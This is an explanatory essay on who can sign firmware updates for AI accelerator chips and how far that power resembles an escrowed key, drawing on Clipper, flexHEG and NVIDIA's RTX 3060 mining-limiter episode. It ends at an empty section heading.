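# Who can sign chip firmware updates, and why that power resembles an escrowed key

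## How signed firmware controls what a chip will do

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's components. It stays on the device when the power is off, and manufacturers can usually replace it after sale. Recent AI chips run new firmware only if it carries a digital signature from an approved signer, normally the company that designed the chip. Some researchers want to use this arrangement for regulation, with firmware enforcing rules such as a limit on how much computation the chip may do or a requirement to prove which country it is in.

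If a chip enforces a rule in updatable firmware, the signing authority, meaning any person, company or group that can produce a signature the chip accepts, can change or remove that rule. It can do this without a hidden backdoor in the design or a spare copy of anyone's encryption key. NVIDIA already has this power over the firmware of its own AI chips because it uses signatures to keep malicious code out. How much this power resembles an escrowed key depends on what happens between someone writing an update and a chip running it.

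### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function computes a fixed-length number from a file of any length. One common function, SHA-384, produces 384 bits whether the input is a sentence or a gigabyte of code. A SHA-384 hash can be used to identify a file because changing a single character produces a very different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same one.

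Anyone can compute a hash, though, so it can't show where a file came from. To show that, the signer uses a pair of linked numbers, keeping one secret (the private key, or signing key) and publishing the other (the public key). The signer needs the private key to produce a signature, which anyone can then check with the public key.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips check firmware with SHA-384 and the RSA signature scheme. The signer picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n and a small number e. The signer then computes a secret number d from p and q. To sign a file with hash h, the signer calculates s = h^d mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone can calculate s^e mod n, and the signature is valid if the result is h.

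A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take p = 3 and q = 11, so n = 33, with e = 3 and d = 7. A hash of 4 gives the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16. The checker computes 16^3 = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches. A forger who knows only 33 and 3 has to split 33 into its prime factors to find 7. That is easy for 33, but the n in NVIDIA's scheme runs to more than 900 digits, and no published method can factor a properly chosen number of that size. (Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it, which blocks some shortcuts.)

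A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the code since it was signed and that a particular party controlled it at that time, according to *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, a paper by Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018) for the US standards agency NIST. The signature does not show that the code is safe or that it still contains a rule from last month's version.

### One update, from build to execution

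To make an update, engineers write the new firmware and compile it into a single file, called an image. Cooper and colleagues distinguish these developers from the signer, who manages the keys and may belong to the same company or an independent one. The signer confirms that whoever submitted the image was authorized to do so, and may require two or more trusted people to approve the request. Software then computes the hash of the image.

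Careful signers keep the signing key in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that takes in the firmware's hash and returns a signature without revealing the key. ND-ISAC (2024), a cybersecurity group for the US defence industry, recommends HSMs because the key never leaves them, which makes it hard to copy. An HSM protects much less against an insider, or an intruder with an insider's password, who can send it a request that looks legitimate. It performs the same calculation whether or not the firmware image is malicious.

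The signed image then has to reach the machine. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* describes this process for the DGX B200, an NVIDIA server with eight Blackwell chips. The operator downloads a package from NVIDIA's support portal, installs it with a command-line tool or over the network, and restarts the affected parts. Some parts switch to the new firmware only after someone cuts power to the whole system. At present, NVIDIA decides what to sign, and the operator decides whether and when to install it. A rule that made updates compulsory would remove the operator's choice.

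In secure boot, the chip itself checks firmware at start-up and runs it only if it has a valid signature. The part of the chip that makes the first check, called the root of trust, must be fixed at manufacture so that nobody can replace it, because all later checks depend on it. The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared hardware specifications for data centres, requires the first boot stage to be immutable and to authenticate the next one.

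On Hopper and Blackwell chips, the root of trust is a small dedicated processor called the FSP, which starts from read-only memory when the power comes on. The server's driver software sends it the location of the first firmware image, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts that image, which then authenticates and launches the larger program that manages the chip. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) inferred much the same sequence by intercepting the launch of an H100 (a Hopper chip) and comparing what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. They used this approach because NVIDIA has published little about how these processors interact.

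Because the public key arrives with the firmware, an attacker could write new firmware, generate a new key pair, sign with the private key and enclose the public one, and the signature would be mathematically valid. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, part of the documentation for an open-source root of trust, therefore requires the chip to use only authorised keys already recorded in its one-time-programmable memory. Caliptra, another open design, from the CHIPS Alliance with contributions from AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA, stores a 384-bit hash of the manufacturer's public keys in fuses, microscopic links that a manufacturer can burn but never restore. For NVIDIA's own chips, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe a key fused onto the chip and write that secure boot allows only firmware signed by NVIDIA to run. The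 fixed value in each chip ties it to its signing authority, and a new owner or a new law does not change that value.

A chip can require its firmware to be signed by the device's owner as well as the manufacturer. CHIPS Alliance (2024), the industry group behind Caliptra, specifies this second signature, and a chip with a hash of the owner's key in its fuses will not start Caliptra's firmware without both signatures.

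An old firmware image keeps its valid signature after a better version comes out, so an attacker could reinstall one with a known flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number on the chip. In CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, every image carries a security version, and fuses hold the lowest version that the chip will run. If a chip runs version 10 and its minimum is 7, the operator can still go back to 7, 8 or 9. Raising the minimum permanently burns another fuse, so a bank of 32 fuses can hold a minimum no higher than 32. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* also warns users of the secure mode that once they install Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later, they have no supported way back to 1.7.1 or earlier.

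Rollback protection matters more for governance than for ordinary security. Suppose a regulator uses a firmware update to add a compute limit to chips already in use. Owners can remove the limit by reinstalling the previous firmware, which still has a valid signature, unless the update also raises the minimum version the chip accepts. In the CHIPS Alliance design, the signing authority controls that minimum too, because only an authenticated image can make the chip burn a version fuse. The minimum does not restrain the signer, who can issue a newer version without the limit.

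Once the image has passed, the chip runs it, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware then prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset. The chip can also produce an attestation, which is a statement of the firmware and settings it is running, signed with the chip's own key rather than the firmware signing key. The fields in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include whether secure boot is on and whether the firmware version matches a reference file. A distant regulator could use attestation to learn that a chip runs version 11, but somebody would have to examine the code to learn that version 11 lacks the limit.

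An attacker can also change a chip's behaviour without a valid signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how someone with physical access can replace the firmware and then disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. On a chip without defences, the check then passes when it should fail. This attack has to be carried out in person on one device at a time, whereas a signed image that is valid for every chip of a model can be used on all of them remotely, and attestation will correctly report the firmware as genuine.

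### Many parts, possibly several signers

Firmware doesn't run only on the main processor. A computer may contain tens or hundreds of small controllers with programmable firmware, according to a draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* written for NIST (Regenscheid, 2017). An AI accelerator board, the circuit board that carries the AI chip, also contains such controllers, and the server around it has many more.

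NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* shows how varied the firmware in one system is. The tray that holds the AI chips has separate firmware for the chips, the switches that connect them, a management controller, a programmable logic chip and signal repeaters from Astera Labs. The motherboard tray adds firmware for Broadcom switches, Intel network adapters, power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, and drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. NVIDIA distributes the update packages in one archive, but the guide does not state whose key signs each component's firmware, and NVIDIA could distribute an image that another company signed.

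More than one of these parts could enforce a governance rule. Petrie and Aarne point out that several manufacturers make components for each accelerator, so adding rules through firmware would not always require the main chip designer's help. One of their candidates is the network interface controller, which carries traffic between servers and can read the AI chip's memory directly. Amazon uses its own controllers in its NVIDIA-based systems. A cap on cluster size enforced by those controllers would presumably depend on Amazon's signing key, and NVIDIA's key would not be enough to lift it.

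### Why updates have to stay

The first objection to freezing firmware at the factory, so that no one can update it, is that firmware has flaws that need fixing. Gu and colleagues cite twelve recent studies of security holes in the AMD and Intel processor features that NVIDIA's protected mode relies on, and those holes need prompt firmware and microcode updates. NVIDIA's B200 release 26.07.1 contains security fixes for the tray of AI chips. On a frozen chip, the first flaw that let a user bypass the governance rule would stay open for as long as the chip worked.

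AI also changes faster than chips can be replaced. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) contrasts that fixed number with the compute used in frontier training runs, which has doubled about every six months. At that pace, compute grows 256-fold in four years, so a limit built permanently into a chip would be outdated well before the chip was retired. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a new built-in mechanism would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, counting from the day the manufacturer starts work on the mechanism.

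The second argument is weaker than the first, because a threshold is one number, and changing it does not require the power to replace the program that reads it. But nobody knows in advance which parts of the code will have flaws, so the power to repair them tends to cover all the code.

### Governing chips by update

Proposals for on-chip governance treat the update channel as an advantage. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), asks whether the US government could deploy changes to its export rules "through a simple software update, backed by secure hardware". It proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless it had valid, current firmware and, where required, a current operating licence (a signed, time-limited permission to keep running).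 Users would therefore have to install patches. CNAS argues that much of the necessary technology is already on commercial chips, that leading firms could supply the missing hardware security in 18 months to four years, and that the scheme requires no secret monitoring or insecure back door.

The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), sketched a certified firmware layer that would carry rules from a multilateral decision process and receive periodic broadcast updates. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed placing an auditable "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could verify claims about the chip's use, such as the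 total compute behind a model, or enforce rules. It could also require a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months, and stop the chip if none arrived. The power to set the rules could rest with anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip compute metering, including flexHEG's version, as still needing research and development.

Both proposals invite comparison with key escrow, an older arrangement in which a third party holds a copy of a key so that an authority can later obtain it. Key escrow is one form of exceptional access, which means any built-in way for an authority to get past a device's protection without the owner's consent. The standard example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US National Security Agency designed and the Clinton administration announced in 1993. Two government agencies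 would each hold one part of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the parts to listen to calls. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), which favours building governance mechanisms into AI chips, cites Clipper as the kind of design to avoid.

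## How far a signing key resembles an escrowed key

People have compared update signing with escrow for at least ten years. In 2014 the Washington Post's editorial board suggested that Apple and Google might invent a "secure golden key" and use it only when a court approved a search. Critics replied that nobody could keep such a key out of the wrong hands. In February 2016, while the FBI was trying to make Apple sign altered software for a locked iPhone, Leif Ryge (2016) pointed out in an Ars Technica article, *Most Software Already Has a "Golden Key" Backdoor*, that almost every program with an update mechanism already depends on such a key. An attacker who can deliver an update and make the existing software accept it as genuine gains all the authority of the program that the update replaces. For an operating system, that means everything on the computer. On his own machine, which ran the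 Debian operating system, Ryge counted nine keys, any one of which would have been enough.

Applied to AI chips, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Key escrow is dangerous because whoever controls the keys has power over every device in the scheme and can use it without the owner's consent.
2. Whoever controls a firmware signing key has a comparable power over every chip that trusts that key.
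3. The signer keeps this power even if the chip's designers leave out every deliberate access feature.
4. The main objections to escrow are objections to this kind of power, so they count against the signing key as well.
5. Conclusion: a chip that enforces governance rules through updatable firmware carries much the same risk as a chip with an escrowed key.

Comparing a signing key to an escrowed key is about right for chips that enforce rules and must accept updates. The comparison is too strong for chips that only report on themselves, and for chips whose owners can refuse updates.

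### Reading data and running code

The Clipper chip shows what an escrowed key does. Two phones encrypted each call with a fresh 80-bit session key. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) describes how the phones also exchanged a "Law Enforcement Access Field" before the call could start. This field contained the chip's identifying number and the session key, which was encrypted with a key unique to that chip. The whole field was then encrypted with a second key, common to all Clipper chips. An investigator who had recorded a call used the common key to decrypt the outer layer, read the number, and took it with legal authorization to the two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department. The agents' two key components together formed the chip's unique key, which the investigator used to decrypt the session key and then the call. The investigator could then listen to the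 call but could not change how the phone worked.

A signing key cannot decrypt data, but it lets its holder make a device run new code, which Ryge treats as a significantly different capability. Someone with a decryption key can quietly collect encrypted traffic and read it later, whereas using a signing key requires an active attack. Once the new code is running, however, it can copy the encryption keys, read stored files and record from a microphone.

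For governance, a signing key is therefore more powerful than an escrowed key, so the word "comparable" in the second premise is misleading. An escrowed decryption key for an AI chip might expose a customer's data or models, but it could not raise a compute limit or switch off a location check. New firmware approved with the signing key could do both, and could also read the data if it ran on the right component.

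Ryge concedes that many people would refuse to call a standard update system a backdoor, since nobody hides it. In *Keys under doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues borrow a definition of exceptional access as access outside "the intended bounds of the original transaction". An escrowed key's only use is to provide such access. A signing key mostly serves the original transaction, since a customer who buys a chip expects repairs, but the same key could sign an image that a government ordered for one customer's machines. Abelson and colleagues consider a similar case, in which police get a warrant that makes a vendor install an upgrade with a monitoring tool on a device with a specific serial number. They count this as exceptional access and write that it raises the same issues.

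The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) noted that "escrow" could also be used more loosely, to describe a corporation that was simply ready to help law enforcement get access to encrypted material. In that sense, every chipmaker that obeys court orders is an escrow agent, so the word is too broad to distinguish one design from another.

### What "residual" means

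The signer's power remains even after designers remove every deliberate access feature. A chip with no escrowed keys, hidden commands, remote shutdown or licence check still accepts firmware from its maker, because somebody has to be able to repair it. The maker's next firmware image could put back any of those features that the hardware can support.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents this as an opportunity. It says states could have AI chips verify their surroundings and lock themselves after tampering, and firmware updates could add these features without physical redesign. If this is right, a chip with no location check or lock today could receive both through its ordinary update channel. A claim that a chip has no kill switch therefore applies only to its current firmware. An auditor may correctly find no hidden features in that firmware and still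 learn nothing about what the next release could contain.

The CNAS working paper that warns against Clipper offers Apple's Secure Enclave as an example of good design. The Secure Enclave is a security module that lets an iPhone or MacBook run only legitimate firmware and operating systems. CNAS objects to Clipper because it had a built-in back door for officials, which the Secure Enclave lacks. But the Secure Enclave does depend on a signer who decides what counts as legitimate, and Ryge calls this arrangement a golden key. Both descriptions are accurate, since CNAS is describing the features Apple built in and Ryge is describing what Apple could add.

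Moving enforcement from firmware into circuitry doesn't necessarily remove a key holder's power over the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks throughout an AI chip, which would need authorization before the chip could be used. These would be much harder for a firmware signer to bypass, but whoever issues the authorizations could stop the chip by withholding them. The paper also acknowledges that outsiders would have to investigate the design, the manufacturing and the loading of keys before they could trust the result.

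### Four objections to escrow

Abelson and colleagues argue that police access would add complexity to systems that are already hard to secure. Developers would have to build new features, secrecy would make those features hard to test, and vendors would have to recognize genuine requests from thousands of agencies. The United States alone has 15,000 police agencies, according to *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2018). Few of these problems apply to ordinary update signing, because the signing system already exists, every release tests it publicly, and requests come from the company's own developers.

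Governance would bring some of the complexity back. If flexHEG chips must update regularly, each one needs a clock, and the signers need a procedure for disagreements over the next update so that a deadlock doesn't lock down every chip (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

An upgrade can add an access feature that the equipment's owner never requested. *Keys under doormats* gives the example of Vodafone Greece, which had not bought wiretapping functions for its Ericsson telephone switch but received them in a 2003 upgrade. Because the company had not ordered the functions, it also lacked the tools to audit their use. Somebody switched the functions on and listened to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. The company discovered this only when some text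 messages failed to arrive.

The objection that escrowed keys create a concentrated target applies almost fully to signing keys. Someone who steals law enforcement's keys gets its access, and a stolen key that every chip of a model trusts can be used to sign firmware for all of them. But signers can protect their keys better. A company that signs one release a month can keep its key offline and split it among several holders. Abelson and colleagues consider both measures impractical for escrow keys because police want data quickly. The Cato Institute's *Has Ray Ozzie Solved Going Dark Problem* contrasts such monthly use with a decryption key that staff would need several times a day, and Bellovin and colleagues agree that frequent use makes access keys much harder to protect.

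Bellovin and colleagues also consider access keys far more valuable than signing keys for most attacks, since an access key opens a targeted phone immediately. For chip governance, the signing key is more valuable. A government that wants to train a model above an agreed limit could use it to lift the limit on every chip it owns, but would gain nothing from reading other people's data.

In chip governance, a signing key is worth more to an attacker than an escrowed key. The Cato Institute article treats security partly as a matter of economics. Protection is adequate when breaking it costs an attacker more than the attacker expects to gain. By that measure, adding a governance rule weakens an otherwise unchanged signing arrangement, because the rule makes the key worth more to steal.

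Forward secrecy is the practice of making a new key for each exchange and deleting it afterwards, so that someone who later steals a long-term key can't read old traffic. Escrow defeats this because somebody has to keep a key that opens past messages. A signing key is much less dangerous in this respect, since stealing one from a chipmaker wouldn't let a thief read recordings of last year's encrypted traffic. But the thief might use malicious firmware to reach data still on the machine, such as stored model weights or encryption keys in memory. Similarly, new firmware can't alter a compute report that a regulator already holds, but it might alter a running total stored on the chip.

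The last objection is about which governments would get access. Abelson and colleagues doubt that German or French organizations would use systems that opened their data to the US government, or that the United States and China could easily agree on one escrow agent. Clipper met the same resistance. According to Monteiro, US companies expected foreign customers to refuse a product that gave access to the US government but not to their own. A foreign buyer of AI chips is in a similar position if one American company's key is fixed in the hardware.

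Sharing a signing key is also harder than sharing access to data. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues predicted in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework* (2018) that if US law required access to phones, most other developed countries would insist on the same, and many would want unlocking centres within their borders. Each centre could in principle be limited to its own country's requests. But a second government with a full copy of a firmware signing key could sign code for everyone's chips, including the first government's.

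### Differences that depend on the owner

Ryge used the comparison to warn about updates, but Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, used it to defend escrow. Under his CLEAR proposal, a phone would store the secret that unlocks it, encrypted with the manufacturer's public key. Police with the phone and a warrant would send the encrypted secret to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it. Manufacturers already guard powerful signing keys, and Ozzie argued that they could guard the decryption key too.

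The Cato Institute article replies that people accept the risk of signing keys because having no reliable way to distribute repairs would be worse. A phone doesn't need an escrowed key to be secure, so designers can leave escrow out, but chips need updates. The analogy is therefore a reason to restrict and watch the signer, but a poor reason to abolish signing.

A signing key differs from an escrowed key in three other ways: an update has to reach the chip, it leaves a signed file behind, and the owner can sometimes refuse it. How much these differences help depends on whether the signer is acting against the chip's owner or with the owner's cooperation.

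A signer who wants to shut down a customer's chips or copy its models needs a route into the data centre. The customer may decline the update, and someone able to analyse the file may obtain it. The Cato Institute article calls misuse of signing keys "intrinsically public" for this reason, and predicts that the vendor will revoke the key once somebody notices. Ford (2016), in *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, is less confident, because a government could make a company sign an image in secret and then keep the target device offline so that no outsider saw the file. That is easy with a seized phone but harder with chips in somebody else's building.

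A signer, or a thief with the key, could give a chip owner firmware without the compute limit. The owner would install it willingly and keep quiet, so delivery would be no obstacle, and the signed file would be evidence only if a regulator saw it. Attestation could reveal a firmware image that isn't on the regulator's list, provided that the regulator asks for regular reports and the new firmware cannot interfere with the part of the chip that produces them. Ordinary escrow has no close equivalent, since a phone's owner rarely wants the police to get in. Most of the reassuring differences between signing keys and escrowed keys come from a debate in which the owner was the victim, but in chip governance the owner may benefit from the key's misuse.

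A signed file can also do harm after it is no longer needed. Fortune's *Uh Oh Microsoft Leaks Golden Keys to Windows Devices* (August 2016) reported that Microsoft had accidentally released a way around Secure Boot that let anyone with administrator rights load another operating system onto a locked Windows phone or tablet.

Of the differences between a signing key and an escrowed key, governance proposals most directly threaten the owner's freedom to refuse an update. FlexHEG's compulsory updates would remove that freedom, though Aarne and Petrie also discuss letting owners choose which updates to install. In practice, the rules could then only become more permissive, and nobody could force an owner to fix a flaw that let the owner escape them.

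### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

In August 2025, NVIDIA published a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Some US policymakers were proposing built-in controls for AI chips, and China's internet regulator had accused the company of already having them, as heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reported. NVIDIA denied the accusation and argued that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers, a single point of failure and a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It wrote that phone features such as remote wipe were no precedent because they are optional software that the user controls.

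NVIDIA's post uses Clipper as a historical lesson, but part of its account is questionable. It says researchers found fundamental flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the software. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze found in 1994, let users fake the access field and escape the escrow. Monteiro notes that nobody ever found a flaw that exposed the encrypted data. According to a National Academies publication, Blaze later described the protocol failures as comparatively minor and fixable. He considered the central key database a more serious problem, because it greatly amplified the risks even though two agencies shared it. NVIDIA's objection to Clipper's centralized weakness is therefore better supported.

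That objection also applies to NVIDIA. A key that can authorize firmware for every chip of a given model is a single point of failure unless the company has divided control of it. The post lists timely patching among the services NVIDIA provides, but does not cover who can sign a patch or what a bad one could do.

NVIDIA could reply that it objects to controls that act without the user's knowledge and consent, and that firmware signing is not such a control. Operators decide when to install an update, so the company's signature alone changes nothing in a running data centre. Removing the signature check would make customers less safe. NVIDIA can also fix a firmware mistake in the next release, while a mistake in a hardwired switch may last as long as the chip. The layered safeguards that the post recommends can also protect the signing key.

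The operator's freedom to refuse is a good defence of optional updates. It supports NVIDIA's claim that signing is different from a kill switch, but it doesn't show that the company could never sign firmware containing one. Operators usually agree to install a release without inspecting all its code, so their consent to the update is not informed consent to everything it does. The defence also fails if a law or an operating licence makes updates compulsory, because the operator must then install the new firmware or lose the use of the chip.

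### Chips that report and chips that enforce

On grounds of user consent, a chip that verifies claims for its owner is easier to defend than one that restricts its owner. Petrie and colleagues make enforcement optional in flexHEG, and Aarne and Petrie describe an international agreement of each kind. In a verification-based agreement, chips produce evidence about how their owners use them, and states respond to a violation by other means, such as ending their own compliance. The user knows what the chip is verifying and can refuse. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as a training run above a set size that has not passed safety checks, and accept new rules only with signatures from all or most of the participating states.

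Someone who misuses the signing key for a reporting chip might make the chip produce false evidence or leak private data. Both are serious, but the owner can still use the chip if it has no way to block work. Someone who misuses the key for an enforcing chip could disable the owner's machines or exempt them from rules that still bind everyone else. That key more closely resembles an escrowed key, because it gives its holder direct power over a device whose owner may object.

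Aarne and Petrie describe an especially bad outcome for chips that enforce rules. One state secretly discovers how to break the rules on many devices, then refuses to sign any update that would change the rules. It could become the only state free of them. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable if it could address the same dangers, partly because other states could respond to a detected violation immediately by dropping their own restrictions.

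Enforcing designs also differ in how precisely they can target a user. A location rule can shut down chips in a region without letting anyone choose among the devices there. A licence tied to one device lets a government act against a particular user, much as Clipper's agents could supply the key to a particular phone. CNAS writes that its version of licensing does not imply a remote shutdown at will, and does not advocate one. Even so, an issuer can stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence and letting the old one run out.

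The firmware of flexHEG's guarantee processor determines whether it enforces rules, so an update could turn a device that only reports into one that blocks. A designer could prevent this by giving the reporting component no physical means of interrupting the AI chip, but the company that signs the AI chip's own firmware might still be able to stop the chip.

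## Listing which rules a signature can change

A compute limit depends on a counter that measures the chip's work, a stored threshold, code that compares the two, and some way of stopping the chip. These parts may sit in different components with different signers, and a change to any one of them can lift the limit.

AI chips already have circuits that count operations. Ansari points out that these counters were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces. They are the easiest part to overlook, because an auditor might assume that nobody can tamper with a circuit. Of three designs for metering compute on a chip, Ansari rates the one that relies on these counters as the weakest against a determined cheat.

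### Five questions for each component

A useful inventory therefore covers every component that runs updatable code or stores a value a rule needs. For each component, it answers five questions:

1. What can someone update?
2. Which key must approve the update?
3. Who holds that key?
4. Which governance rule depends on this component, and for what (measuring, comparing, stopping or reporting)?
5. Can an update change the list of keys that the component accepts?

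Some components are easy to leave off the list. In the H100 NVL, a device called the CEC checks the chip's firmware before allowing it to start, according to an NVIDIA product brief quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024). The CEC needs its own entry because anyone who could replace its code might be able to switch off the check. Workload code may need an entry too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI developers, would have AI chips check signatures on the small programs that make up a workload as well as on firmware. This would add a key whose holder could decide what the chip may compute without changing the firmware.

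The holder of a key can be hard to identify. Petrie found little public documentation of AI chips' security features, and NVIDIA's update guide for its B200 servers doesn't identify who signs each supplier's firmware. If a component's signer can't be identified, the inventory should record the signer as unknown, meaning that an unknown party can change any rule that depends on that component.

The fifth question matters because a signer who can add a key can share its power, or keep some of it after the original key is revoked. According to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), carmakers typically hold a root key and use it to authorize the intermediate keys that sign firmware. An auditor who reads only the root key from the chip will miss everyone who holds an intermediate one. FlexHEG's rules could be even easier to change. Petrie and Aarne would let different kinds of update need approval from different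 parties, and an update could also alter the rules for accepting later updates. For example, if a device needs ten governments' approval for an update, all ten could approve one that lets a single government approve later updates alone.

### Sorting the answers into layers

A chip's rules sit in five layers, ordered from hardest to easiest to change. The first is fixed circuitry and boot code, which can be changed only by making a new chip. The second is one-time fuses, which hold values such as the hash of the accepted keys and the minimum firmware version. The third is firmware, which changes whenever its signer approves a new image and somebody installs it.

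The fourth layer is parameter files and licences, data that the firmware reads, such as a compute threshold or a permission to run. They may carry a different party's signature. The last layer is host software, which runs on the server's main processor and includes monitoring programs and the drivers that let the operating system use the chip. Whoever runs the server can usually replace host software, unless a lower layer checks its signature.

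Whoever signs a layer also controls whatever that layer checks. If firmware checks licences, the firmware signer can make the chip accept any licence, or none, but the licence signer cannot control the firmware. For each rule, the auditor should therefore follow the chain of checks down to the lowest part that anyone can still change.

A mechanism's name doesn't reliably show whether it is implemented in hardware, firmware or software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "hardware-enabled" for mechanisms that may need only a change to firmware or drivers. New hardware may also add a signer. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor could plug into a spare expansion slot in an existing server, and the processor's maker would then sign its firmware.

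### The mining limit on the RTX 3060

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards that NVIDIA wanted to sell to gamers. On 18 February, NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for the GeForce RTX 3060, due on sale a week later, would recognize features of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining speed by about half.

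That description puts the rule in host software, but NVIDIA soon added that "it's not just a driver thing." In a statement that TechPowerUp (2021) reported the next day, Bryan Del Rizzo, its public relations director for GeForce, described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS (the card's firmware). According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, the company believed this handshake would stop users from removing the limit.

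In the second week of March, NVIDIA gave a beta driver, version 470.05, to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. Two technology sites found that an RTX 3060 with this driver could mine at full speed. In TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, Del Rizzo said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the limit in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver.

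*NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explained that by then it was too late to undo the release. The card checked signatures on drivers and firmware, and it accepted this driver because NVIDIA had signed it. The driver had no expiry date and many people had copies, so miners could keep using it indefinitely. Every earlier driver for the card had limited mining, so owners had no version without the limit until NVIDIA itself released one. Nobody had to steal a key to remove the limit, though intruders did steal signing certificates from NVIDIA in 2022.

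The mistake removed only part of the limit. Other checks still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the motherboard. The driver also ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Smith estimated that an unlimited card could earn about $5 a day.

NVIDIA's repair came on 29 April, with driver 466.27. RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would need that driver or a newer one. NVIDIA didn't explain how the cards would enforce this, but Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, made an educated guess. NVIDIA had probably burned a fuse or two in the new chips so that they would refuse older firmware, and the newer firmware would refuse older drivers. Filling in the inventory on that basis gives this result:

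| Layer | Part in the mining limit | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed circuitry and boot code | Took part in the handshake | Nobody after manufacture |
| One-time fuses | From mid-May 2021, probably a minimum firmware version | NVIDIA, before sale |
| Firmware (BIOS) | Took part in the handshake; later probably set the minimum driver | NVIDIA, by signing a new version |
| Parameter files and licences | None known | Nobody known |
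| Host software (driver) | Detected mining and slowed it | NVIDIA, by signing a new version; owners chose which signed version to install |

NVIDIA held every key in the table, so the handshake protected the limit from everyone except NVIDIA. However many layers the company divided the rule among, one bad driver release was enough to undo most of it.

The repair also left the earlier cards unchanged. Smith reported that NVIDIA would not label the revised cards differently, so nobody could tell from the box whether a card would run the faulty driver. An inventory therefore has to record individual devices, or at least production batches, as well as models. A higher version number also doesn't always mean a newer driver. Driver 466.27 was newer than the faulty driver, 470.05, because NVIDIA was developing several series at once, so a check that only refused lower numbers would have let the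 faulty driver through. The separate security version in the CHIPS Alliance specification avoids this problem if the signer remembers to raise it.

In October 2022 NVIDIA removed the limit again, apparently on purpose. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that driver 522.25 lifted it for all those cards, with no mention in the release notes. An RTX 3080 Ti owner had found the card mining at twice its usual speed. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reported the same change in a Linux driver. Little was at stake, because Ethereum had stopped using mining a month earlier. But owners learned of the change by measuring their cards, and an inventory made in September would have been wrong by mid-October.

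The mining limit was a commercial restriction on a consumer product, and a limit agreed by governments would presumably be tested more carefully before each release. But the incentives were the same as for many governance rules, because the owner wanted the restriction gone and had good reason to keep a signed file that removed it.

### Fleet Intelligence

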